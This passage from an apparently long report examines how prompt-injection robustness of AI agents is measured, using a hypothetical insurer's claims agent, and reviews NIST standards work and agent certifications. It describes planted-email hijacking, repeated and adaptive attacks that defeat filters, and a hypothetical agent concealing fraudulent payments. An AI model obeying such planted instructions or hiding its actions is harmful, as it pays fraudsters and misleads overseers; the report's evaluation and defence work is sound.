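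Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls the model the company's most robust so far on an external injection benchmark. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

OpenAI separates direct attacks, which arrive in the chat, from indirect attacks, which arrive in material the agent reads. The claims agent is mainly at risk from indirect attacks. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often against attacks that came through tools and outside content. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October scores for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for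 indirect ones. If these scores are the percentage of attacks resisted, about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded.

A buyer can't tell from these figures whether GPT-6 Sol or Opus 5 is safer, because the companies ran different tests. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by the spring of 2026. Anthropic tested four kinds of agent work and showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI published one score, from known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no prompt-injection score for Gemini 3, and Meta used AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

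Anthropic also changes its own tests. It assessed Claude Sonnet 5 in June partly with a new benchmark, so some of the model's results have no equivalent in older system cards.

Results can also vary widely by type of task. According to VentureBeat, attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding test that allowed 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate rose to 78.6% with repeated attempts. Additional safeguards lowered the latter figure only to 57.1%. An insurer that saw only the coding result could underestimate the risk of using the same model to operate a claims portal.

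### One model, eight success rates

Claude Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model, but several testers have published figures for it. The contest figures come from Dziemian and colleagues, the figures for "very strong" attacks from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the browser-use figures from Anthropic.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
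|---|---|
| Every attempt on it in the contest | 0.5% |
| Successful attacks on all the contest's models, tried again on it | 2.5% |
| Very strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Very strong attacks, ten attempts | 33.6% |
| Very strong attacks, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Browser use, model alone | 8.0% |
| Browser use, older safeguards | 7.6% |
| Browser use, improved safeguards | 1.4% |

A vendor could honestly quote any of these figures. The last three also show how much the rate depends on the product around the model. Anthropic cut it from 8.0% to 1.4% by adding safeguards to the same model, so a company that uses the model without those safeguards can't claim the lower figure.

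The 2.5% in the second row depends on where the attacks came from. The replayed attacks were mostly ones that had worked on weaker models, and these rarely worked on stronger ones. None of the attacks collected from the Qwen3 VL model succeeded against Opus, but the 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded against the other models at rates from 44% to 81%. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore make it look more secure than it is.

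A larger collection of attacks is not necessarily better. In the contest, 63 nearly identical attacks worked across 21 scenarios and nine models, so the 8,648 successes represent far fewer separate weaknesses. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

### When someone writes new attacks

Tests that the US government published in January 2025 show most clearly that old attacks make agents look more secure than they are. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models.

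CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model. The team developed them on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others it had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the bank, travel and chat settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system the agent works in.

The agent was the same in both tests. The 11% result measured how well the model resisted attacks that were already public, and was little indication of how well it would resist attackers who had studied it. Models in late 2026 are much more robust, so the 81% result doesn't apply to them, but the same gap between public and tailored attacks can appear with any model.

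Defences have the same problem. An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and changes the attack until it works. Dziemian and colleagues cite an October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks easily defeated defences with reported attack success rates of 0%. A developer who tests a new filter only on attacks that predate it is likely to overestimate its effectiveness.

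CAISI also fixed faults in some of AgentDojo's scenarios and added more serious injection tasks, such as running a malicious program and copying all of a user's cloud files. Two companies that report an "AgentDojo score" may therefore have used different versions.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A fraudster can send more than one email. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

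1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A claims agent that resists 99% of planted emails is therefore more likely than not to pay an attacker who sends 100 of them.

Real attempts are not fully independent, and the figures for Opus 4.5 show how much this matters:

| Attempts | Formula, starting from 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
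| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

This is likely because the formula applies the average success rate to every scenario, when in some the attack succeeds within a few tries and in others it fails however often the attacker tries. CAISI saw the same pattern when it tried five injection tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula would have predicted almost 100%.

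This is only partly reassuring for the insurer. Both averages include scenarios in which attacks keep failing, but a fraudster can abandon those and concentrate on one that works. Fraudsters may also learn from each refusal, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed.

The same arithmetic limits what a perfect score can prove. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 trials without a failure. A clean run of 300 trials therefore supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For a clean run of n trials, the upper limit is about 3/n. For the 129 browser scenarios in which nobody hijacked Opus 5, the limit is about 2.3% if each scenario counts as one trial.

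The insurer might want the chance of a wrong payment over 100 planted emails to stay below 5%. The rate per email would have to be below about 0.05%, and showing this would take roughly 5,800 trials without a wrong payment. Software can run that many trials overnight, but writing enough different attacks is harder, because 5,800 copies of one email would show only that the agent resists that email.

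All these limits assume that the trials resemble the attacks the agent will meet. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that an outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each against the Auto Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found no successful attacks. Under that assumption, the 720 trials put the limit near 0.4%. Heaton also reports that a researcher then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

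### A safe model on one benchmark can look unsafe on another

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer would choose the same model if they used a different agent-safety score. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to planted instructions. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks that its own user requests. R-Judge tests whether a model can read records of agents' work and identify the unsafe ones.

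Eighteen models completed every benchmark except AgentDojo, which only five completed. The benchmarks ranked the models quite differently, as the scores of four models show. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge: harmless records recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
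| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but the second-worst InjecAgent score. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well partly because it can't complete the task. AgentDojo is meant to detect this problem by giving agents the injection task directly.

R-Judge's main score has a different flaw, which is that a program can beat some models by answering "unsafe" every time. The score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, the program would catch all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69, higher than those of five of the 21 models with usable results.

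The benchmarks are still useful despite these disagreements, but it is a mistake to use any one of them as a general safety score. Wang and colleagues expected some of the disagreements, because refusing a criminal user and ignoring instructions in a planted email are different skills. AgentHarm scores agreed fairly well with scores on a separate test of harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.72 after controlling for the models' general knowledge. In a more recent example of disagreement, Claude Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test reported in Anthropic's system card, but it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model tested there.

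The audit is limited because Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, and all of the models are now old. Across their first seven models, AgentHarm and R-Judge results had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models that did well on AgentHarm did badly on R-Judge. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Many claims about which benchmarks agree may rest on similarly small samples. The audit had only five AgentDojo results, too few to show whether AgentDojo agrees with InjecAgent, although both test prompt injection.

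### Why a model's score is not a company's score

Most benchmarks also leave out much of what the claims agent does. In their keyword search, Naik and colleagues found few benchmarks that cover authorisation, consequential actions or an agent's memory. They may have missed some that use other terms, but the true numbers are unlikely to be high.

An authorisation test might involve a policyholder asking the claims agent about a neighbour's claim. A memory test might involve planting a false note in January and checking whether the agent acts on it in March. The Gray Swan contest couldn't have exposed that memory weakness, because each attack had to work within one turn.

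An average over many tests also gives equal weight to very different harms. CAISI's 57% average covered five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to copying a user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The insurer could tolerate an agent that often sends a stranger a harmless reply, but not one that occasionally pays a stranger $50,000. CAISI recommends looking at each task separately as well as the average.

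Two companies can build agents on the same model, with the same benchmark score, and face very different risks. Suppose two insurers use such a model for claims agents, and each receives 50 planted emails a month, each with a 2% chance of getting the agent to attempt a wrong payment. The first insurer lets its agent pay directly, so if the emails are independent it has about a 64% chance of at least one wrong payment that month. The second has a clerk who catches nine out of ten bad payments, which reduces the chance to about 10%. Among the benchmarks that Naik and colleagues examined, ST-WebAgentBench, which scores whether agents complete tasks within an organisation's policies, comes closest to taking such controls into account.

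The insurer could test its own agent instead. CAISI has published its improved version of AgentDojo, and Gray Swan has released its contest software without most of the attacks but offers to run the full set. With some work, the insurer could add garages, policies and payments to either. This would give it a much better estimate for the claims agent if the test copy had the same permissions, filters and approval steps as the real one. But no other insurer would have taken the same test, and even the shared tests for particular tasks that MLCommons plans for its ladder would grade only the agent.

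The insurer would then have to do the same for its office assistant and its coding agent. To combine the three results into one company-wide figure, it would need to know how many strangers can reach each agent, what each agent can do and how much a successful attack would cost. Benchmarks don't provide this information, and the insurer can't benchmark an agent that is missing from its inventory.

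## The US government's agent standards work at NIST

Several of the schemes described so far come from organisations that also sell training, memberships or software. NIST is a US government body that sells no security products, and companies outside government already follow its cybersecurity documents. If it published requirements for agents, the insurer, its business partners and its regulator could all refer to the same text. By early December 2026, NIST had twice asked the public for advice on agents, published drafts and finished guidelines on access tokens, but had not finished a standard for securing agents.

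### How "AI" became "SI"

NIST's agent standards work appears under two sets of names because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). NIST began renaming its projects before that deadline.

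| Older name | Name since autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI (artificial intelligence) | SI (super intelligence) |
| CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| COSAiS, the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems | COSIS, the Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems |
| NIST AI 100-2e2025, a taxonomy of attacks | SP 2400-102e2026, the draft of its new edition |

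CAISI had an even earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, as ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but the new official term covers ordinary systems too. Under NIST's terminology, the insurer's claims agent was an AI agent in January and is now an SI agent. NIST has not changed its older documents, so readers have to search for both terms. The abbreviation also clashes with SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, where "SI" has long stood for "System and Information Integrity". Control SI-10, for example, covers checking the input to any information system.

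### The questions of January 2026

CAISI published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) on 8 January and accepted replies until 9 March. It covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. That includes the claims agent, which pays out money, but not a chatbot that explains policy terms.

CAISI concentrated on three risks that come from the model inside the agent: hostile data, including prompt injection; backdoors deliberately placed in a model; and models that cause harm without any attacker, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective. It also set aside the flaws that agents share with other software.

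Six of its nine priority questions concern measurement or the state of practice:

- 2(a): Which safeguards could improve agents' security, and how mature are they in research and in practice?
- 2(e): Which existing guidelines matter most for agents, and how widely do developers and users follow them?
- 3(a): How can developers find and assess weaknesses, and how mature are those methods?
- 3(b): How could someone assess the security of one particular agent, and what information would help?
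- 4(b): How far have companies got with undoing an agent's unwanted actions?
- 4(d): How can companies watch for threats in the places where agents act, and how mature are those methods?

"Maturity" here describes a method. A respondent might say, for example, that permission limits are mature and automatic rollback is not. CAISI didn't ask how to grade a company's security or compare it with its peers' security. Question 3(b) comes closest, but it concerns one agent at a time, so even perfect answers wouldn't let the insurer compare itself with other insurers.

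### What the respondents wanted

CAISI received more than 80 substantive replies, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a survey for the Technology Policy Institute (Wallsten and Lam, 2026). The most common request, made by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was for NIST to add guidance on agents to its existing frameworks rather than build a new one.

Many respondents ranked indirect prompt injection as the main threat, and several said that companies can't rely on the model to resist it. Perplexity and CrowdStrike, among others, wanted at least one layer outside the model that enforces fixed rules. At the insurer, the payment system could refuse any transfer to an account that isn't on the approved claim, even if an email had hijacked the agent.

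Anthropic and Microsoft objected to the federal definitions of a security incident, which fit poorly when an authorised agent causes the harm. For example, the claims agent could pay the wrong person using its own valid credentials, without anyone having broken in. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a design for monitoring agents as they run, intervening and reporting incidents.

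Among the respondents, Google wanted benchmarks specific to agents, while Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the CVE list for ordinary software. Researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%. An agent that handles 10,000 claims a month would fail ten times a month at the lower figure and about once in ten months at the higher one.

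In May, NIST published its own account of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that security worries hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The summary is final, but it records opinions and sets no requirements.

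### The three pillars of the AI Agent Standards Initiative

While the replies were still coming in, CAISI launched a broader programme on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the reason as a fear that, without confidence in agents and ways for them to work together, companies would face a fragmented market and slow adoption. The programme has three pillars:

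1. Standards: NIST helps industry to write standards for agents and promotes US leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Protocols: NIST and the National Science Foundation support open-source protocols, the shared rules by which agents connect to tools and to each other.
3. Research: NIST studies agents' security and identity.

The third pillar of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) includes security evaluations meant to inform "protocol development and consumer comparison". This is the closest thing to a promise of a common measure. A public comparison of office assistants would help the insurer choose one, but NIST gave no date for it and didn't say which products it would test. It also wouldn't compare the companies that run the products.

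CAISI also planned listening sessions for April on barriers to adoption in finance, health care and education. The sessions were to cover adoption in general, of which security is only one part.

### Agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence builds working examples of security from products already on the market, and in February it proposed doing this for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that would show how a company can tell agents from people, limit what each agent may do, link it to the person it acts for and log its actions. The project would also track where an agent's information came from. The payment system could then require a clerk's approval for the next payment after the claims agent reads a stranger's email.

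The paper consists mostly of open questions, some of them hard. For example, Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take. They also ask what limits the damage once a prompt injection succeeds.

The first phase would cover only a company's own agents. If a garage chain's agent started negotiating repair costs with the insurer's claims agent, the garage's agent would be out of scope. The three suggested use cases are office work, security operations and software development. Office work and software development fit the insurer's office assistant and coding agent well, but none of the three resembles the claims agent, which pays people who write to it.

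The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a conference session on 10 November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The demonstration was still "planned" nine months after the paper came out.

The team has meanwhile begun a series of blog posts based partly on the responses. The first, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published on 27 August, describes five bad habits from decades of identity management that companies are repeating with agents. Its examples from an insurer are invented.

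| Habit | At the insurer | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Lending an agent a person's login | The log shows that a clerk made the claims agent's payments | Give the agent its own identity, tied to whoever operates it |
| Keys that last for months or years | A payment key sits in a settings file | Issue short-lived credentials |
| Broad access | The claims agent can read every customer's file | Limit access to the task |
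| Running an agent under a user's local account | The coding agent can do anything the programmer can | Run it in a sandbox |
| Asking people to approve everything | A clerk clicks "allow" 300 times a day | Ask less often, for instance by having the clerk approve a whole plan |

Most of the technology for this exists. Suppose the claims agent needs to pay a garage $900. With the standards Fisher names, the payment could work like this:

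1. The agent proves its identity to the insurer's authorisation server.
2. The server issues a token, a digital pass that works only in the payment system, only for five minutes and only for $900 to the garage's account.
3. The server ties the token to a secret key that the agent holds. Someone who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key.
4. The payment system checks the token and the key, makes the payment and records it under the agent's name.

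This protects the insurer against stolen credentials, but it may not stop prompt injection. If the server accepts whatever account number the agent asks for, a planted email can still change that number, and the payment to the fraudster will carry a valid token. To prevent this, the server would have to take the account number from the approved claim.

Some of the underlying technology is also less settled than vendors suggest. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the main login standards, told CAISI that people expect more detailed control over agents than existing identity systems provide.

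A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. These posts are advice from NIST's engineers, and nobody can certify a company against them.

### Control overlays for one agent and for several

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls for information systems in general. NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections from the catalogue for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. An overlay adapts such a selection to one kind of use, including only the relevant controls and explaining how to apply them. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and guidance.

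The controls in the first column below are real. The adaptations are invented, because NIST has not published any for agents.

| Existing control | What it requires in general | Possible adaptation for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-5, Separation of Duties | Nobody controls a sensitive process alone | The agent that checks a claim can't approve its payment |
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Each account has only the access its tasks require | The agent loses access to a customer's file when the claim closes |
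| AU-2, Event Logging | The organisation decides which events to log | The log includes every tool call and what the agent had read before it |
| SI-10, Information Input Validation | The system checks its input | Outsiders' text counts as untrusted even if its format is valid |

An overlay for several agents would also have to address problems such as how the claims agent can verify that a message came from the office assistant.

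NIST published the project's concept paper on 14 August 2025, proposing five overlays: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and controls for AI developers. On 8 January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, which would cover, for example, a model that estimates repair costs. The next notice on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, is dated 20 October and announces the change of name. The page still lists the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed use cases, with no draft of either.

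A finished overlay would have no maturity levels, so if two insurers adopted it and one applied it far better, the overlay would not measure the difference. But it would give assessors a common list of controls to check, and companies that already use SP 800-53 could add it to their existing audits.

### Shared terms before shared measurement

On 9 November, NIST (2026) released the draft attack taxonomy, SP 2400-102e2026, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and invited comments until 18 December. This edition focuses on attacks on agents and the defences against them, whereas the previous one covered attacks on machine learning in general. The draft classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also has a glossary and a separate index of attacks on agents. NIST wants later standards and practice guides to use these terms.

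Suppose testers send the claims agent 1,000 planted emails. The agent tries to make a wrong payment in 50 cases, a clerk stops 45 of them, and the agent conceals two of the five payments that go through. Three insurers with identical agents could report attack success rates of 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%, depending on whether they count attempts, completed payments or concealed payments as successes.

The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. In CAISI's 2025 hijacking tests, attacks tailored to one model succeeded far more often than public ones, so a success rate means little unless the tester says what the attacker knew. Shared terms would let testers state such conditions briefly, but someone would still have to decide which ones everyone should use.

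In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its definition of "control incident" leaves out actions caused by prompt injection, even though these may be what a company is worried about.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to running and reporting automated benchmarks of language models and agents. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March. Better reporting could help a buyer notice that two developers had used different versions of the same benchmark.

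It would not make a benchmark resemble real work, as researchers at Princeton pointed out in their comment on the draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*. They had run more than 500 benchmark tests on 14 leading models, using twelve measures of reliability. They called their findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of reports that agents perform differently in use than on benchmarks.

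### What the insurer could use today

| Document or project | Status in early December 2026 | Use to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, the control catalogue | Final | A source of general controls to adapt itself |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Final | A structure for managing AI risks in general |
| NIST AI 100-2e2025, the older attack taxonomy | Final | Terms for test reports |
| Guidelines on protecting access tokens | Final since 15 September 2026 | Protecting the claims agent's credentials |
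| Blog posts on agent identity | Published advice | A list of habits to check for |
| SP 2400-102e2026, the new attack taxonomy | Draft, open for comment until 18 December | Newer terms for attacks on agents, which may change |
| NIST AI 800-2, on benchmarks | Initial draft, comments closed 31 March | Questions to ask about a vendor's scores |
| Agent identity demonstration | Planned | None yet |
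| Single-agent and multi-agent overlays | Proposed, with no draft | None yet |

The token guidelines are probably the most useful of the recent documents. NIST (2026) designed them to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. They appear to be the final version of a draft that Fisher recommended in August. They apply to people's tokens as well as agents', so the insurer can follow them without waiting for agreement on what is special about agents.

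A sensible first project for the insurer would be to find every credential its three agents use, replace the permanent ones and remove access the agents don't need. It could then write its own small overlay for the claims agent, like the invented one above. This would make the agent safer, but it would not produce a score, and another insurer's overlay might contain quite different controls.

### Is NIST too slow?

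NIST's guidance on agents is voluntary, and NIST expects industry to lead in writing standards. This is sensible because the technology changes quickly. A rule that required today's best filter could oblige companies to keep it after attackers had learned to defeat it. Respondents to CAISI cited research in which adaptive attacks bypassed defences more than 90% of the time. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, argued that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer. CCIA has an interest in opposing such rules because its members would have to comply with them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that TechNet, another industry group, asked for practical guidance and real-world testing in a "collaborative, iterative approach".

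Companies can also come under strong pressure to follow voluntary documents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often shape procurement and what supervisors expect of financial companies. Wallsten and Lam think that a published NIST standard would probably become a test of reasonable care in negligence cases, and that insurers would use it when deciding whom to cover. The insurer's own regulator might therefore expect it to follow the same standard that it applies when selling cyber insurance to a garage chain.

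Wallsten and Lam warn that if NIST builds its guidance around one design for agent identity, the company behind that design could gain a lasting advantage. ACT, an association of app developers, feared that guidance written for giant cloud companies would shut out small companies. An open process with hundreds of responses makes both outcomes less likely, but it takes time.

The delay also carries risks. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told CAISI in *Agent Security RFI* that the field lacks mature frameworks, and predicted that without them companies would either hold back too much or press on until a serious breach forced a correction. In March, Anthropic called CAISI's questions urgent. Nearly 16 months after the overlay concept paper, there is still no draft overlay, even for single-agent systems. Companies have been connecting agents to their email and payment systems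 during that time.

Jesse Dunietz, who works on AI standards at NIST, said in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* that the people who write standards had barely worked out how to evaluate older, predictive systems when agents arrived, and that most organisations still use the older systems. That helps to explain why NIST might outline the predictive AI overlay first, though this order is less helpful to a company whose agent can already issue payments.

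Publishing faster would also carry risks, as with the control objectives the Cloud Security Alliance released before public review. A hasty NIST overlay would do more damage, because regulators and courts might rely on it.

But the criticism of NIST's pace is stronger than the criticism of its voluntary approach. NIST can publish a voluntary document quickly if it makes the document's status clear. It released its predictive AI outline as a discussion draft, not a standard, and could do the same for single agents. Companies would then have specific controls to debate, and the insurer could compare its own overlay with a public one.

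## Certificates and international standards

NIST offers no certificate for agents, so a buyer who wants outside proof of an agent's security has to look elsewhere. Suppose the insurer considers replacing its home-made claims agent with one from a software supplier that holds two certificates. For ISO/IEC 42001, an outside assessor examined how the supplier manages AI. For AIUC-1, assessors examined the agent itself, but nobody has yet examined it while connected to the insurer's files and payment system.

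### ISO/IEC 42001 and STAR for AI

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation governs its AI. An auditor might ask an agent's supplier who can approve a new use of AI, how it assesses the risks and what it did about the last problem it found. The auditor doesn't attack the agent to test its security. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard targets the management system rather than the agent's behaviour.

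A buyer can still learn something useful from a certificate. Only Microsoft could fix EchoLeak, so Copilot's customers depended on Microsoft having people ready to deal with the flaw. A supplier with a working management system is probably better prepared to handle such flaws than one without.

The certified company decides what the audit includes. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, by the audit firm Sensiba, tells companies to define their management system and identify the AI roles and systems that belong in it. A supplier might have included the chatbot it sells to shops but left out its claims agent, so an insurer considering that agent should start by reading the scope on the certificate.

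STAR for AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance programme, builds on the same certificate. At Level 1, a company answers the AI-CAIQ questionnaire about itself and the Alliance publishes the answers. At Level 2, the company also needs ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The levels reflect the amount of outside checking, so a company at Level 2 isn't necessarily more mature than one at Level 1. The insurer could use the published answers to compare two suppliers question by question, which is more than most schemes offer. However, neither level requires anyone to test the agent by sending it a planted email.

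The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* describe how an auditor would assess one of the underlying controls, for audit management. The auditor looks for written procedures and checks whether a model's risk determines how often and how deeply auditors examine it, so a supplier could pass based on its records.

### What AIUC-1 requires of an agent

AIUC, a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 specifically for agents in 2025. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six domains. AIUC attached it to its *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system.

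| Domain | Requirements | Example for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | It can reach only the data its task requires (A003) |
| Security | 10 | Outsiders attack it, including with planted instructions (B001) |
| Safety | 12 | It doesn't give policyholders medical advice (C004) |
| Reliability | 4 | It can't use its tools for unauthorised actions (D003) |
| Accountability | 15 | A named person approves a change of model (E004) |
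| Society | 2 | It has guardrails against use in cyber attacks (F001) |

The filing describes a case much like the insurer's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The supplier would have to show its transaction limits, its records of tool calls and the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools. Under a separate AIUC-1 requirement, D004, outside testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions or open restricted data. These requirements are much stronger than the SANS questionnaire, on which a company can earn the top score for testing, regardless of the results.

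AIUC divides the controls under each requirement into those a company "should" implement and those it "may" implement. Transaction caps are a "should", but human approval for sensitive uses of a tool and a unique, verifiable identity for each agent are only "may" controls. A certified claims agent could therefore send payments without a person's approval.

At least five whole requirements are also optional, including human review of high-risk outputs (C007) and a way for users to pause or stop the agent (C009). It is odd that C009 is optional, because AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that staff should be able to pause an agent and that companies should test whether this works. The requirement for a breach plan partly covers this, but it mentions freezing the system only as an example. Two agents with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different sets of requirements, so the insurer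 should ask the supplier which optional ones it chose.

### How the assessment works and how long it lasts

Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, says most organisations take four to eight weeks to get through the assessment. Joe Sigman works for Schellman, an accredited AIUC-1 auditor. After the supplier has decided which agents to include, the process runs as follows:

1. AIUC compares the supplier's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and lists the gaps.
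2. AIUC helps the supplier to close them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent, looking for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls.
4. An accredited auditor examines the evidence.
5. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, while the audit is annual. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Quarterly testing partly addresses OWASP's complaint that certification loses value once an agent is running. But several of the agent projects that OWASP tracked released updates at least daily, and an agent updated daily would go through about 90 versions between tests.

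A large number of tests can also mislead. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, reports that its certification involved 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. That is about 417 per category if AIUC spread them evenly. Resisting 417 planted emails would not be enough to show that the claims agent's risk from 100 such emails is below 5%. That would take roughly 5,800 trials without a failure.

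Test counts also differ between certified companies. IT Brief UK reports that UiPath, an automation company, was evaluated against more than 2,000 risk scenarios. The difference doesn't show whether ElevenLabs' agents are safer than UiPath's, because the companies sell different products and a larger test can consist of easier attacks. ElevenLabs says the process also produces pass and fail rates for each risk category. The insurer would learn far more from those rates than from the total number of tests or the certificate alone.

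UiPath's certificate also shows why scope matters. It covered three products (Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot), so a customer of any other UiPath product can infer very little from it. Zeltser says AIUC-1 lets the supplier decide what counts as an agent and which agent to certify. He warns that a certificate for "the agent", with no version or list of tools, probably doesn't cover what the buyer will use.

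### Who is paid for the certificate

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too high. The supplier also chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor known to be strict might lose business.

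AIUC also helps suppliers close gaps, which adds to the problem. International rules bar bodies that certify management systems from also consulting on them, because they would be judging their own advice. AIUC advises the supplier in step 2 and tests the result in step 3. This makes certification quicker, but a buyer has to trust AIUC to test its own suggestions as strictly as anyone else's.

AIUC's founders reply that lax testing would cost them money, because their insurance business would bear losses on the agents they certify. That incentive would be strong if AIUC carried the risk itself, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC earns commission on policies from a partner insurer. If so, the partner pays most claims and has a good reason to demand hard tests, while AIUC risks future commission and its reputation. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it has an interest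 in how buyers see AIUC.

At least one such policy already exists. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that it covers the actions of ElevenLabs' agents when customers deploy them. A buyer needs to know who can claim under such a policy, how much they can claim, and whether it covers losses caused by tools the customer added. If the claims agent pays a fraudster through the insurer's own payment system, the supplier's policy may not cover the loss.

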